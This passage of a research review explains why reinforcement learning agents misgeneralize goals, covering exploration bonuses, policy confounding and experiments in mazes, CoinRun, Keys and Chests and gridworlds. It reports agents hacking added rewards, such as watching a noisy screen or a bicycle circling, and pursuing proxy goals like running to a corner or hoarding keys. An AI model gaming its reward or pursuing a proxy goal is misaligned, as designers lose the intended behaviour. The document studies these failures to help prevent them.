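where f̂(s) is the output of the trained network. The error tends to be small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones. Like a count bonus, it can raise the estimated value of an action only after the agent has collected it. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that such bonuses encourage an agent to return to a surprising place but don't encourage the first visit. A mouse that has never turned into a corridor gets no signal from the novelty at the far end.

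State-visitation entropy scores a whole policy instead of paying for each step. If d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, with later steps discounted, the entropy is

−Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

A policy that divides its time equally among four states scores 2 bits, and one that always stays in the same state scores 0.

Information gain requires the agent to hold beliefs about which of several possible worlds it is in. If an observation moves the probability of each world Q from q(Q) to p(Q), the reward is

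Σ p(Q) log₂ (p(Q)/q(Q))

With an information-gain bonus, an agent receives 1 bit for an observation that settles which of two equally likely worlds it is in, and nothing for an observation that was equally likely in both, however rare that observation is.

### The alarm and the display

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a small environment in which several of these rewards favour experience from which the agent learns less. The environment is a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses permanently between two modes. In inspection mode, the first display reading shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, the first reading is random, and afterwards the agent's choice of button determines the digit displayed and a fair coin determines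 its colour. The agent knows this rule from the beginning, so it learns nothing from the display. In both modes, display readings alternate with reports of whether the alarm is ringing.

They compare policies by asking whether one policy's records could substitute for another's. A procedure may transform the records and add random numbers, but it must work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. An inspecting agent's records can substitute for those from play mode because they contain the startup answer and the alarm reports, and the procedure can simulate the display from the known rule. The reverse is impossible because, after any finite silence, an alarm that will ring later looks the same as one that never will. The procedure then has to guess the startup answer, and its error is at least one half in one of the two cases. For a policy that inspects with probability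 s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

The count bonus nevertheless favours play. For any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the total bonus skips inspection. In inspection mode nearly every reading is zero, so the bonus for another zero keeps shrinking. Over n steps, one repeated reading earns a total of about 2√n, while four equally frequent readings earn about 4√n. Play mode earns less than 4√n because half its readings are alarm reports, nearly all of them zero, but it still earns more than inspection mode.

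A reward for surprise has the same effect. Viteri and colleagues analyse a version that gives a reward of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that a perfectly rational forecaster assigned to the observation. At startup, both modes have four equally likely readings, so the first reading gives 2 bits. After that, every display reading in play mode gives another bit, because a fair coin determines the colour, while the dark display gives nothing. The forecaster can't predict the coin better than chance, so the rewards in play mode never stop. Only policies that skip inspection maximize this reward, whatever the discount factor. The result doesn't carry over directly to RND, because RND's target is a fixed function of what the agent sees. With only four possible readings, its error could shrink towards zero as they recur.

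Empowerment, a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation, also favours play. The buttons control the digit on an active display and nothing when the display is off. This control is worth 1 bit at each display reading. The long-run average is (1 − s)/2 bits per step, which is highest when the agent never inspects.

The result for state-visitation entropy comes from a separate environment with three states. One action at the start reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works, and the other actions lead to states that reveal nothing about it. Every policy that maximises entropy in the least favourable world goes to a random, uninformative state and stays there. The formula averages over many runs, so if each run ends up in a random state, the visits are spread evenly even though no single run explores anything.

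Information gain favours inspection in the alarm environment for every discount factor below 1 and every finite scoring period. Without discounting or a time limit, however, the total information gain is 2 bits for every policy. An agent in play mode eventually hears any alarm that is going to ring, and the longer it hears nothing, the more confident it becomes that none will. Its average uncertainty approaches zero, although a later alarm always remains possible.

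Some other rewards for changing beliefs can favour learning slowly over learning more. Suppose one option reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. All sixteen combinations are equally likely at first. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities, the first option gives 1.875 and the second gives 1 at each step, or 3 in total. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so it correctly favours the first.

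Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always rewards better exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent starts by giving every world a nonzero probability. If some policies produce records that can substitute for those of any other policy, exactly those policies get the highest score. The finite number of worlds matters because even the least likely world has a fixed probability above zero, so an error that is small on average can't be large in any single world. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, with probabilities that shrink towards zero, so a large error can persist among the unlikely ones.

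For a mouse in a maze, the relevant unknown is which reward function applies. Suppose the mouse is equally likely to be rewarded for reaching the cheese or for reaching the corner. If the cheese is in the corner, arriving there earns the same reward either way, so the mouse gains no information about the goal. If the cheese is elsewhere, reaching either place reveals which one is rewarded, a gain of 1 bit. Bonuses for counts, surprise, influence or uniform visitation don't measure this difference, so a maze with constantly changing wallpaper could earn a larger bonus than one with the cheese outside the corner. Information gain measures it only if the agent's beliefs cover possible reward functions, and not just how the doors work, for example.

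This is a reason to be careful about what a bonus rewards, but it doesn't show that novelty bonuses usually fail to separate goals. Misplaced cheese is an unusual sight, so a count bonus may well draw the mouse to it. The results also describe policies that maximize each reward exactly. An agent that ends up always choosing play may still have tried inspection many times during training.

### Exploring states that don't matter

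A novelty bonus can lead an agent to explore irrelevant states, as a comparison of two trained agents shows. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, which gives the agent one target state and no external reward. The agent heads for states whose learned representations resemble that of the target, and states along unsuccessful routes gradually lose their resemblance. The comparison agent received a reward for reaching the target plus an RND bonus, with the target reward weighted twice as heavily.

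Both agents trained in a square maze with four rooms, starting in one corner with the target in the opposite one. In the first variant, one room had an extra coordinate that changed at random at every step, which the agent could observe but not influence. In the second, the agent could move freely along an extra dimension that was irrelevant to reaching the target. Bastankhah and colleagues divided each maze into cells and measured the share of cells each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

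| Maze | Cells | RND agent | Single-goal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 121 | 82% | 90% |
| Random extra coordinate in one room | 371 | 91% | 36% |
| Irrelevant extra dimension | 1,331 | 65% | 40% |

The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the target. The noise affected performance less. In the standard maze, the single-goal agent reached the target 98 per cent of the time and the RND agent 90 per cent. The noise lowered these rates by about 8 and 11 per cent respectively.

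An agent can raise its share of visited cells by watching static, so a high share is poor evidence that the data contain the situations that matter. But the single-goal agent was given its target from the beginning, an advantage that a designer worried about proxy goals doesn't have. "Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to that target. If two candidate goals differed along the extra dimension, the RND agent's extra visits could be the useful ones.

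### When the bonus changes the best policy

An exploration bonus is added to the task reward, and the agent learns to maximize the sum. Suppose the mouse starts beside a flickering screen that pays a bonus of 0.001 per step and never becomes familiar. With a discount factor of 0.999, watching it forever is worth 0.001/(1 − 0.999) = 1. Cheese 20 steps away is worth 0.98, and eating it ends the episode, so the best policy for the combined reward is to watch the screen. A mouse that does this is hacking the reward, which became flawed when the designer added the bonus to prevent goal misgeneralization.

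*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) collects real cases. In one, an agent given a bonus for unpredictable observations got stuck watching a screen of random images. In another, a simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards its destination rode in small circles, because each circle included a stretch in the right direction.

A classic solution, potential-based shaping, restricts the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ to the form

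F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as its closeness to the cheese. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel. Two steps, for example, contribute

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't affect where it starts. The bicycle would lose the reward it gained on one side of the circle when it rode around the other.

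The shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the gaps between policies stay the same. In training, the corner-seeking mouse's return is still αc lower than the cheese-seeker's. If α is zero, both remain optimal. This kind of shaping may help the mouse learn faster, but it doesn't increase the advantage that the training reward gives the right goal.

Novelty bonuses generally don't have this form, as the survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, so they may change which policy is optimal. They usually depend on the agent's whole training history, not just on the states before and after a step. Forbes and colleagues therefore convert them. Their simplest method adds the bonus as usual during an episode and subtracts the total at the last step, adjusted for discounting. A more general version can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. Both require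 that episodes end and that a bonus not depend on later actions. In two small grid environments, the conversions kept agents from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases sped up training.

An older method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, multiplies the bonus by a factor that starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero before training ends. The agent then finishes training on the task reward alone. This works if enough training remains for the agent to unlearn any habits it picked up from the bonus.

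These methods did less well in a harder test. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried all three in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rewards so sparse that agents struggle to find any without a bonus. Protecting the optimal policy had made the bonus less useful for learning, and none of the three methods outperformed plain RND.

Their alternative, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would otherwise alter which actions are optimal. If an action's task return is 0.10 below the best action's, for example, its advantage from the bonus must stay below 0.10 so that it remains the worse choice. The exact rule uses the true value of each action, which the agent's networks can only estimate. Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS improved on plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

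However, the rule is not enough for proxy goals, because it only keeps the optimal policies optimal, and Theorem 1 is about policies that are close to optimal. An action whose value is 0.10 below the best one can come much closer to it once the bonus is added, so a policy that training on the task reward would have ruled out may be within ε of optimal on the combined reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it preserves how far each action falls below the best one.

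Designers can also keep the bonus out of the task reward. In the method of Wahab and colleagues, the agent learns the value q(s, a) of each action from the task reward alone and computes a separate bonus b(s, a). During training it chooses the action with the highest q(s, a) + b(s, a). The bonus comes from the errors of several networks, each of which learns to predict a random value function. Untried actions tend to have large errors, so the bonus encourages the agent to try them. The method outperformed RND on several classic exploration problems. Wahab and colleagues expect the errors to shrink to zero as the networks learn, leaving a policy that follows q alone, but only under certain conditions, since such networks can get stuck or diverge.

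## How a settled policy narrows what the agent experiences

Early in training an agent takes many routes, if only by accident, but once an exploration bonus has faded, it mostly repeats what has worked and keeps to a few. Along those routes, one observation can become a perfect substitute for another, and the network may stop using the one that matters. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this effect policy confounding. The designers' generator made the cheese and the corner coincide in the cheese mazes, whereas in policy confounding the agent's own regular behaviour makes two things coincide, even though the environment allows one to occur without the other.

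### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a grid maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent sees a green or purple signal on the starting square. Reaching the goal of that colour gives a reward of 1, reaching the other goal gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start, so its network also receives a record of past observations.

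Early in training the agent wanders, so it can reach any location after either signal and must remember the signal to pick the right goal. In time it learns a short route to each goal. After a green signal it moves up at once and follows an upper path, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows a lower path. The two paths don't overlap, so from the second step onwards the agent can choose the right goal from its location alone. Training then no longer penalizes a network that ignores the remembered signal.

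Suau and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that learns only from data gathered by the current policy. They then tested the agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slide between the upper and lower paths. The signal and the rewards stayed the same, and an agent could have made the same crossing in the original maze. The agents' returns fell sharply. An agent that chooses its goal by location alone picks the wrong one whenever the ice moves it to the other path.

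To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers gave the network the same observations twice, once with the signal's colour switched, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a large effect on the upper right-hand square, where the agent makes its final choice. By 100,000 steps, it had no effect there but a larger effect on the starting square than before.

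The pressure to keep using the signal depends on q, the share of training episodes in which the agent strays onto the other path. Ignoring any penalty for steps, an agent that remembers the signal earns 1 per episode, and one that goes by location earns (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. If q is 0.01, the difference is only 0.02, which may well be too small for training to correct. q plays the same role as α in the cheese mazes, but the designer's generator fixes α, whereas q shrinks as the agent's policy settles.

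### What the agent can afford to ignore

Suau and colleagues define a state representation as the subset of observed variables that the agent keeps. A representation is Markov if those variables are enough to predict the reward and the next represented state, for every action in every state. In the T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the initial signal and the current location.

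To be π-Markov, a representation only has to meet the same condition in the states that a policy π visits, and for the actions π takes there. Under the settled policy, location alone is enough from the second step onwards. Under a policy of never moving, the agent needs no variables, because its reward never changes.

The difference between the two shows up when someone intervenes. For an agent that follows the settled policy π,

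R(L = green goal) = +1

R(do(L = green goal)) = +1 or −1

where L is the agent's location. The first line gives the reward when the agent has walked to the green goal in its usual way. In the second, "do" means placing the agent there whatever the signal was. A policy confounds a representation if the two can differ, either for rewards or for what happens next. Suau and colleagues prove that this is the case whenever a π-Markov representation leaves out part of a smallest Markov one.

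A settled policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. In a grid world with a fixed starting square and a visible clock, an agent that always takes the same route is in the same place at step 6 every time, so it can choose its actions by the clock without observing where it is. If something delays it by one step, it takes every later action in the wrong place.

Two other test environments show that the effect doesn't depend on one maze. In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it always starts near the key, so it has the key by the time it approaches the door and can stop keeping track of whether it does. The test starts it near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent sees its full position, but its best route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the number that gives its row. The test forces it into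 the bottom row.

In all three environments, the PPO agents' test returns rose and then fell as the agents committed to one route. Longer training did harm here because the agents stopped collecting the experience that would have corrected them, whereas it could help in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

### Keeping older experience in the data

The remedies Suau and colleagues tried all keep a wider range of trajectories in the training data. The most successful was to switch to a deep Q-network (DQN), which stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from samples of it, so its data include routes that the current policy no longer takes. In all three environments, DQN agents still performed optimally in the test version long after they had settled on a route.

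The buffer has to be large enough to retain the agent's early exploration. In the T-Maze, a buffer that held 100,000 steps of experience worked. When it held only the last 10,000, it no longer included that exploration, and test performance declined.

Continued randomness also helped in some cases. DQN agents with the small buffer did well in the T-Maze if they kept choosing a random action 10 per cent of the time instead of stopping after 20,000 steps. Replacing 20 per cent of the PPO agent's actions with random ones stopped its performance on the ice from declining. Randomness helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door, probably because a few random steps almost never take an agent the length of the corridor without the key. Random steps help if they lead to the states that distinguish a habit from the full solution.

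Noise also has a drawback, because enough of it changes which policy is best. An agent walking along a cliff, for example, should stay further from the edge if its steps are unreliable. Suau and colleagues don't present any of these remedies as a complete answer. They designed the environments as simple teaching examples and leave open how often policy confounding occurs in realistic settings.

### Giving rare experience more weight

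PPO belongs to a family of methods that make each sampled action more or less probable in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's value Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s. More often it is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the average return from that state under the current policy. Programmers usually subtract V(s) because it makes the updates less noisy. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that it also weakens policy confounding.

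The argument concerns a network that treats several states as one, for example because it uses only the agent's location. Its estimate of V is then an average over all those states, weighted by how often the agent is in each. Suau proves that the advantage equals

A = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃)

Here P is the probability, given what the network retains, that the agent is in this exact state and takes this action. Q̃ is the average value of the other state-action pairs that share the same representation. The more routine a pair is, the closer P is to 1 and the smaller the factor (1 − P).

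Suau works through an example in a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key but may learn to ignore this. At location 6, next to the door, moving right has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Those values never change, but the advantages do:

| Probability of taking the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
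|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the score is Q, every ordinary arrival at location 6 pushes the agent towards moving right with a weight of 1. Moving right without the key has a weight of 0, so the mistake doesn't directly discourage moving right. If the score is the advantage instead, the push from ordinary arrivals shrinks to nearly zero as the policy settles, while the rare mistake pushes the other way with nearly full weight.

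Both scores produce the same update when averaged over unlimited data. They differ in practice because a real batch is small and may contain no arrivals without the key. Such a batch strongly reinforces the habit if the score is Q, but hardly changes the policy if the score is the advantage.

Suau tested this in the same three grid worlds, with PPO and a simpler method, REINFORCE. Agents trained on Q-values did well in the original environments but badly in the test versions, while agents trained on advantages did well in both. When Suau switched the colour of the signal in the T-Maze after 100,000 steps of training, the Q-value agents reacted only on the starting square, but the advantage agents reacted throughout the maze.

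PPO failed in the 2023 experiments even though it normally uses advantages. Suau hypothesizes that this happened because most PPO programs also normalize the advantages, rescaling each batch to a standard spread. If nearly all the advantages in a batch are tiny, rescaling makes them large again. Consistent with this, PPO agents with normalized advantages did badly in the Key2Door test. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

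Giving rare experience more weight can't supply experience that is missing. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the weighting. In the T-Maze, the advantage agents kept using many of the equally short routes, while the Q-value agents settled on one for each signal, so the advantage agents also had more varied data. The theorem assumes that Q comes at least partly from the returns the agent received, not entirely from a network with the same blind spots. Suau draws no conclusions about larger environments and says that advantages don't guarantee a representation based on the true causes of reward.

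### Shortcuts that leave the goal unclear

A T-Maze agent that slides across the ice and then heads straight for the wrong goal might fit Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, because it looks competent but earns little reward. But the experiment gives little reason to think it has a different goal. The agent has no consistent preference for green or purple and goes to whichever goal matches the path it is on. The tests with the switched signal show which observation its network does not use. They are consistent with an agent that still aims for the rewarded goal but has lost the information about which one that is.

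Key2Door is a more borderline case. An agent that walks to the door without the key could have the goal of reaching the door, with the key only a stop on its usual route. It could equally have the intended goal but infer from being near the door that it has the key. Testing the agent from one unusual starting point can't show which explanation is right.

In simulated robots, a narrow range of experience can cause plain incompetence. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents in four environments and had each one take over midway through other agents' successful runs. In the hardest environment, with a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9 per cent of ordinary tests but in 81.6 per cent of takeovers from other PPO agents. Each agent kept its balance in its own posture, and the states different agents visited hardly overlapped. With a four-legged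 robot, which is easier to keep upright, the same kind of takeover failed only 3.5 per cent of the time.

Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding. Lan and colleagues propose a remedy that also resembles a large replay buffer. During training, they sometimes restart the agent from a state on one of its own old trajectories. For one algorithm, this cut takeover failures by more than a factor of three in most settings. A robot that falls over isn't competently pursuing any goal, so these are failures of capability, not goals.

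Shortcuts can also come from the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) discusses agents that play the video game Pong against an opponent whose paddle follows the ball by a fixed rule. Trained agents use the height of that paddle to estimate the height of the ball. If the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent, the agent plays worse, although the game is no harder. More exploration would hardly help, because the agent can't change the opponent's rule. Here too the agent appears to have the intended aim of returning the ball, but it uses an unreliable cue to locate it.

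### When skill changes the surroundings

A policy that is still improving can also take the agent into states it has rarely met. Tree Gridworld, an example from Shah and colleagues, has a 10-by-10 grid with at most ten trees, and the agent earns 1 for each tree it chops. The environment never resets. The agent learns as it acts, and its training data consist of everything that has happened so far. If fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one appears with probability

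r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

where n is the number of trees left and r_min is one in a million. This gives 0.29 for nine trees, 0.09 for one tree and one in a million for none. In the long run the agent can't chop trees faster than they grow, so it does best by leaving most of them standing.

At first the agent acts at random and rarely chops anything, so the grid is usually full of trees. Getting better at chopping then helps whether the goal is to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. As the agent improves, its chopping makes trees scarce, and the two goals then require different behaviour. Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the grid at once. The agent kept chopping when only one to three trees were left, and most copies lost all their trees.

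Reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learned to spare the last few trees, and later it chopped readily only when at least seven were standing. With r_min set to zero, the trees never grew back and the agent never recovered.

More random actions early in training would not have prevented this, because an agent that acts at random leaves the grid full of trees, and only an agent that chops well sees it nearly empty. As in Shah and colleagues' game with monsters and shields, the agent's success removed the conditions it had learned under.

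Shah and colleagues count the deforestation as goal misgeneralization. To measure how greedily the agent chopped, they ran its policy in test grids where trees regrew at once, and scored it from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the greediest possible chopping. Around the time of the first peak in reward, the score was clearly above 0 even in grids with one to three trees. The agent was therefore chopping competently, but its goal is harder to establish, because an agent with the intended goal would have behaved the same way if it had not yet learned how slowly the last trees regrow. Its later recovery, with the reward unchanged, fits both a misgeneralized goal and this gap in its knowledge.

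### Following instead of exploring

The evidence for a different goal is stronger in the game where an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, created the game and trained the agent that Shah and colleagues later tested. After the first sphere, each correct one gives a reward of +1 and each wrong one gives −1. The order is random in each episode, and the agent may follow it in either direction. With five spheres, a guess at the whole order has a one in twelve chance of being right, so an agent that relies on trial and error loses a lot of reward. It loses much less by copying a scripted expert that knows the order.

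The researchers measured the agent's reliance on the expert with the score

½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's total reward in an episode. The other terms are the agent's total reward with the expert present throughout (A_full), absent throughout (A_solo) and present for the first half only (A_half). An agent that makes no use of the expert scores about 0. One that can only follow scores about 0.75, and one that follows and then remembers the route scores about 1.

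In a small, flat world with four spheres, the score rose to 0.75 and then to nearly 1. Then it fell towards 0 while the agent's reward kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order by experiment. The researchers wanted an agent that learns from others, so in a second run they enlarged the worlds step by step as long as the score was high. This agent never began working out the order by experiment. They trained their best imitator in a similar way, also varying the terrain, the obstacles and the expert's speed.

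That agent copied the expert faithfully. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle it completed went in the direction the expert had shown. It also copied mistakes, and kept following the expert when the expert switched to a wrong order halfway through an episode. When the expert showed a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent repeated the wrong path alone. With Shah and colleagues' wrong-order partner, it scored far worse than a random policy.

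The goal "reproduce the path you were shown" describes what this agent does with a good partner, with a bad one, and after a partner has left. Its fit across all three conditions is better evidence for that goal than one wrong turn on the ice. "Stay close to the partner" is less accurate because it would not explain why the agent repeats the path alone.

The agent could have avoided the losses without knowing the right order, because standing still would have earned about zero. Instead, it kept following and collecting penalties. It may still not meet Shah and colleagues' capability condition, since it failed to solve the task in a test episode without an expert.

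The agent may never have learned to treat a penalty as evidence against its partner, because its expert partners in training were nearly perfect. More exploration by the agent could not have made them wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore propose training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns when to copy and when to explore for itself.

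## Experiments that vary the share of distinguishing situations

Training with unreliable experts would give an agent more situations in which copying the expert and earning reward require different behaviour. To see whether such a change affects the learned goal, researchers train several agents, varying the share of distinguishing situations in training or a setting that controls it. They then test all the agents in the same new levels and record what each one pursues when the goals conflict.

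### CoinRun: a few misplaced coins

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Getting the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The coin is normally next to a wall at the right-hand end, so "run to the end" fits the training data as well as "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the enemies and got to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

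The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. They measured capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, in levels like those it had trained on. They measured goal misgeneralization, in which the agent reached the end without the coin, in levels with randomly placed coins. When 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins, goal misgeneralization became much less common, and larger shares reduced it further.

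An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, as a baseline for these counts. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed it less often than this, so they may have been slightly drawn to it. Shah and colleagues found no clear sign of this when they replicated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. Their agent, trained with the coin always at the end, earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

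The random coins may also have made capability failures more common. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented an early version of the results. A commenter, adamShimi, read its graph as showing that random coins in 2 per cent of levels cut goal failures to about a third, but that capability failures became more frequent as the share of such levels rose. adamShimi guessed that the agents had learned that running right wasn't enough, but hadn't become skilled enough to do anything better.

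Shah and colleagues widened the range of positions the coin could take in every level, rather than moving it to any position in a few levels. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

That agent may not have learned to seek coins in general. It always starts at the left, so a policy of running right and taking any coin that comes into view would do well wherever the coin was. The test shows that a modest variation in training was enough for good behaviour in CoinRun, but it doesn't show whether the agent learned to seek coins or to run right and take the coins it sees.

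### Cheese near the corner

A similar share of distinguishing situations helped less in the mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region from size 1 (the corner itself) to size 16. They then tested each agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found it somewhat surprising that the agents still headed for the corner when it no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

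The share of distinguishing levels can't explain this result if the only proxy is the exact corner. Suppose the region contains sixteen open squares. The cheese is away from the corner in fifteen of sixteen mazes, so α is about 0.94, far above any plausible tolerance. But a mouse that goes to the upper right region and looks for cheese there does well in all sixteen, so α is close to zero for the proxy "search the upper right region".

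Each larger region rules out one proxy but leaves a broader one that still fits. The value of α therefore depends on which two goals are compared, and a designer who raises it for the obvious proxy may leave it near zero for a similar one. This may also be why a narrow range of positions was enough in CoinRun but not here. An agent running to the right passes through the whole level, whereas a mouse heading for the upper right may never come near cheese in the lower left.

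Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner and otherwise within a square region around it. With ordinary training, the agents did badly when the cheese was elsewhere in the maze, at every region size the researchers tried.

### Keys and Chests: when a means becomes a goal

The agent learned to go to a place in the coin and cheese experiments, but in Keys and Chests it learned to collect keys, which were only a means to the reward. The game is a maze with keys and locked chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it and uses up one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earns reward.

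Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those too.

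Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this because picking up keys happened more often than opening chests and was correlated with reward in training. adamShimi proposed a slightly different description, in which the agent aims to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. The two descriptions differ in what the agent should do once no keys are left.

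In Keys and Chests, unlike the original coin and cheese experiments, the proxy never fitted the training reward perfectly. An agent that values keys too highly will sometimes detour for one when it should be opening a chest, which slightly reduces its discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.999, delaying a chest by 50 steps loses about 5 per cent of its value. The training reward did favour the right goal, but apparently too weakly. The original Keys and Chests experiment used only one pair of ratios, so we can't tell from it how many key-rich mazes would have been enough.

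### Monster Gridworld: when the information is already there

Shah and colleagues varied the length of training episodes in a game with apples, shields and monsters. The game starts with five of each on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent receives +1 for an apple and −1 when a monster attacks it. It can carry up to ten shields, each of which can destroy one monster. Longer episodes contain more of the distinguishing situation, a grid without monsters.

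Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps. For each length, they trained ten agents from random starting points for at least 3 billion steps. They discarded the best and worst agents at each length and tested the other eight in 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100 and 200 steps behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

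An agent with the most extreme version of the proxy would always prefer shields to apples, and one with the intended goal would prefer them only when monsters were around. The 25-step agents were between the two, since they collected useless shields but still collected some apples in the empty grid.

Shah and colleagues point out that even the 25-step episodes contained the information needed to distinguish these goals. The agent ate some apples and earned reward for them, but it never earned reward for picking up a shield. Someone reading the training records could have listed which events raise reward, which lower it and which do neither, and concluded that shields are pointless once the monsters are gone.

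Training doesn't lead the agent to this conclusion, because it adjusts the policy according to the returns. In 25-step episodes, a policy that always prefers shields earns nearly as much as one that prefers them only when they are useful. Training can distinguish the two only if states in which they act differently occur often enough for the difference in return to matter. A learner that built a model of the rewards and planned with it could in principle make better use of the same records, but these agents did not do this.

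The records from Monster Gridworld show what earns the reward, unlike those from mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, but the policies earn nearly the same return. A designer who checks only whether the data distinguish the goals could therefore miss the problem. It is more useful to ask how much return an agent with the wrong goal would lose in training.

Shah and colleagues don't report what share of steps were free of monsters, so we don't know exactly how much it varied. Changing the episode length also affects other things, such as how far ahead the agent benefits from planning and how much use it can get out of a shield, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of monster-free states. Still, the close match between the 100-step and 200-step agents makes it likely that those states were what mattered.

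### From one level in 100,000 to one in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels much more finely. They built three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. Each square had a 25 per cent chance of being a wall, and episodes lasted at most 128 steps. Each kind of maze had two generators, one for ordinary levels and one for levels that mostly distinguish the goals. Agents trained with domain randomization, which draws random levels from a fixed mix. Each new level came from the second generator with probability α. The researchers tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, along with 0 and 1 for comparison.

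| Environment | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed to prevent misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, returns fell on a test set of 256 distinguishing levels. To check that the agents had learned the wrong goal rather than just become less capable, the researchers also scored them on the proxy goal. As the intended return fell, the agents reached the corner or the dish more often, or carried more keys than they could use. They still did well in ordinary levels.

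The program ran 256 mazes at once and collected 128 steps from each before drawing a new batch, so 200 million steps would cover roughly 1.6 million mazes. At α = 0.01, the cheese was away from the corner in about 16,000 of them, yet ordinary training still produced mice that ran to the corner. Methods that deliberately replay levels where the agent does badly avoided this problem in the same environment with the same share of such mazes.

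At that share, ignoring misplaced cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.01, a drop that a designer would have had trouble noticing. Walls block every path to the cheese in about 18 per cent of the ordinary mazes, so even a perfect mouse would earn nothing in those.

Results also differ between cheese positions, which the average does not show. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one agent from each training setting and tested it in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square but a different cheese position in each. As α rose, the agents found the cheese in more positions, but some still had blind spots, or particular positions where they failed. An agent can therefore learn to seek the cheese in only part of the maze.

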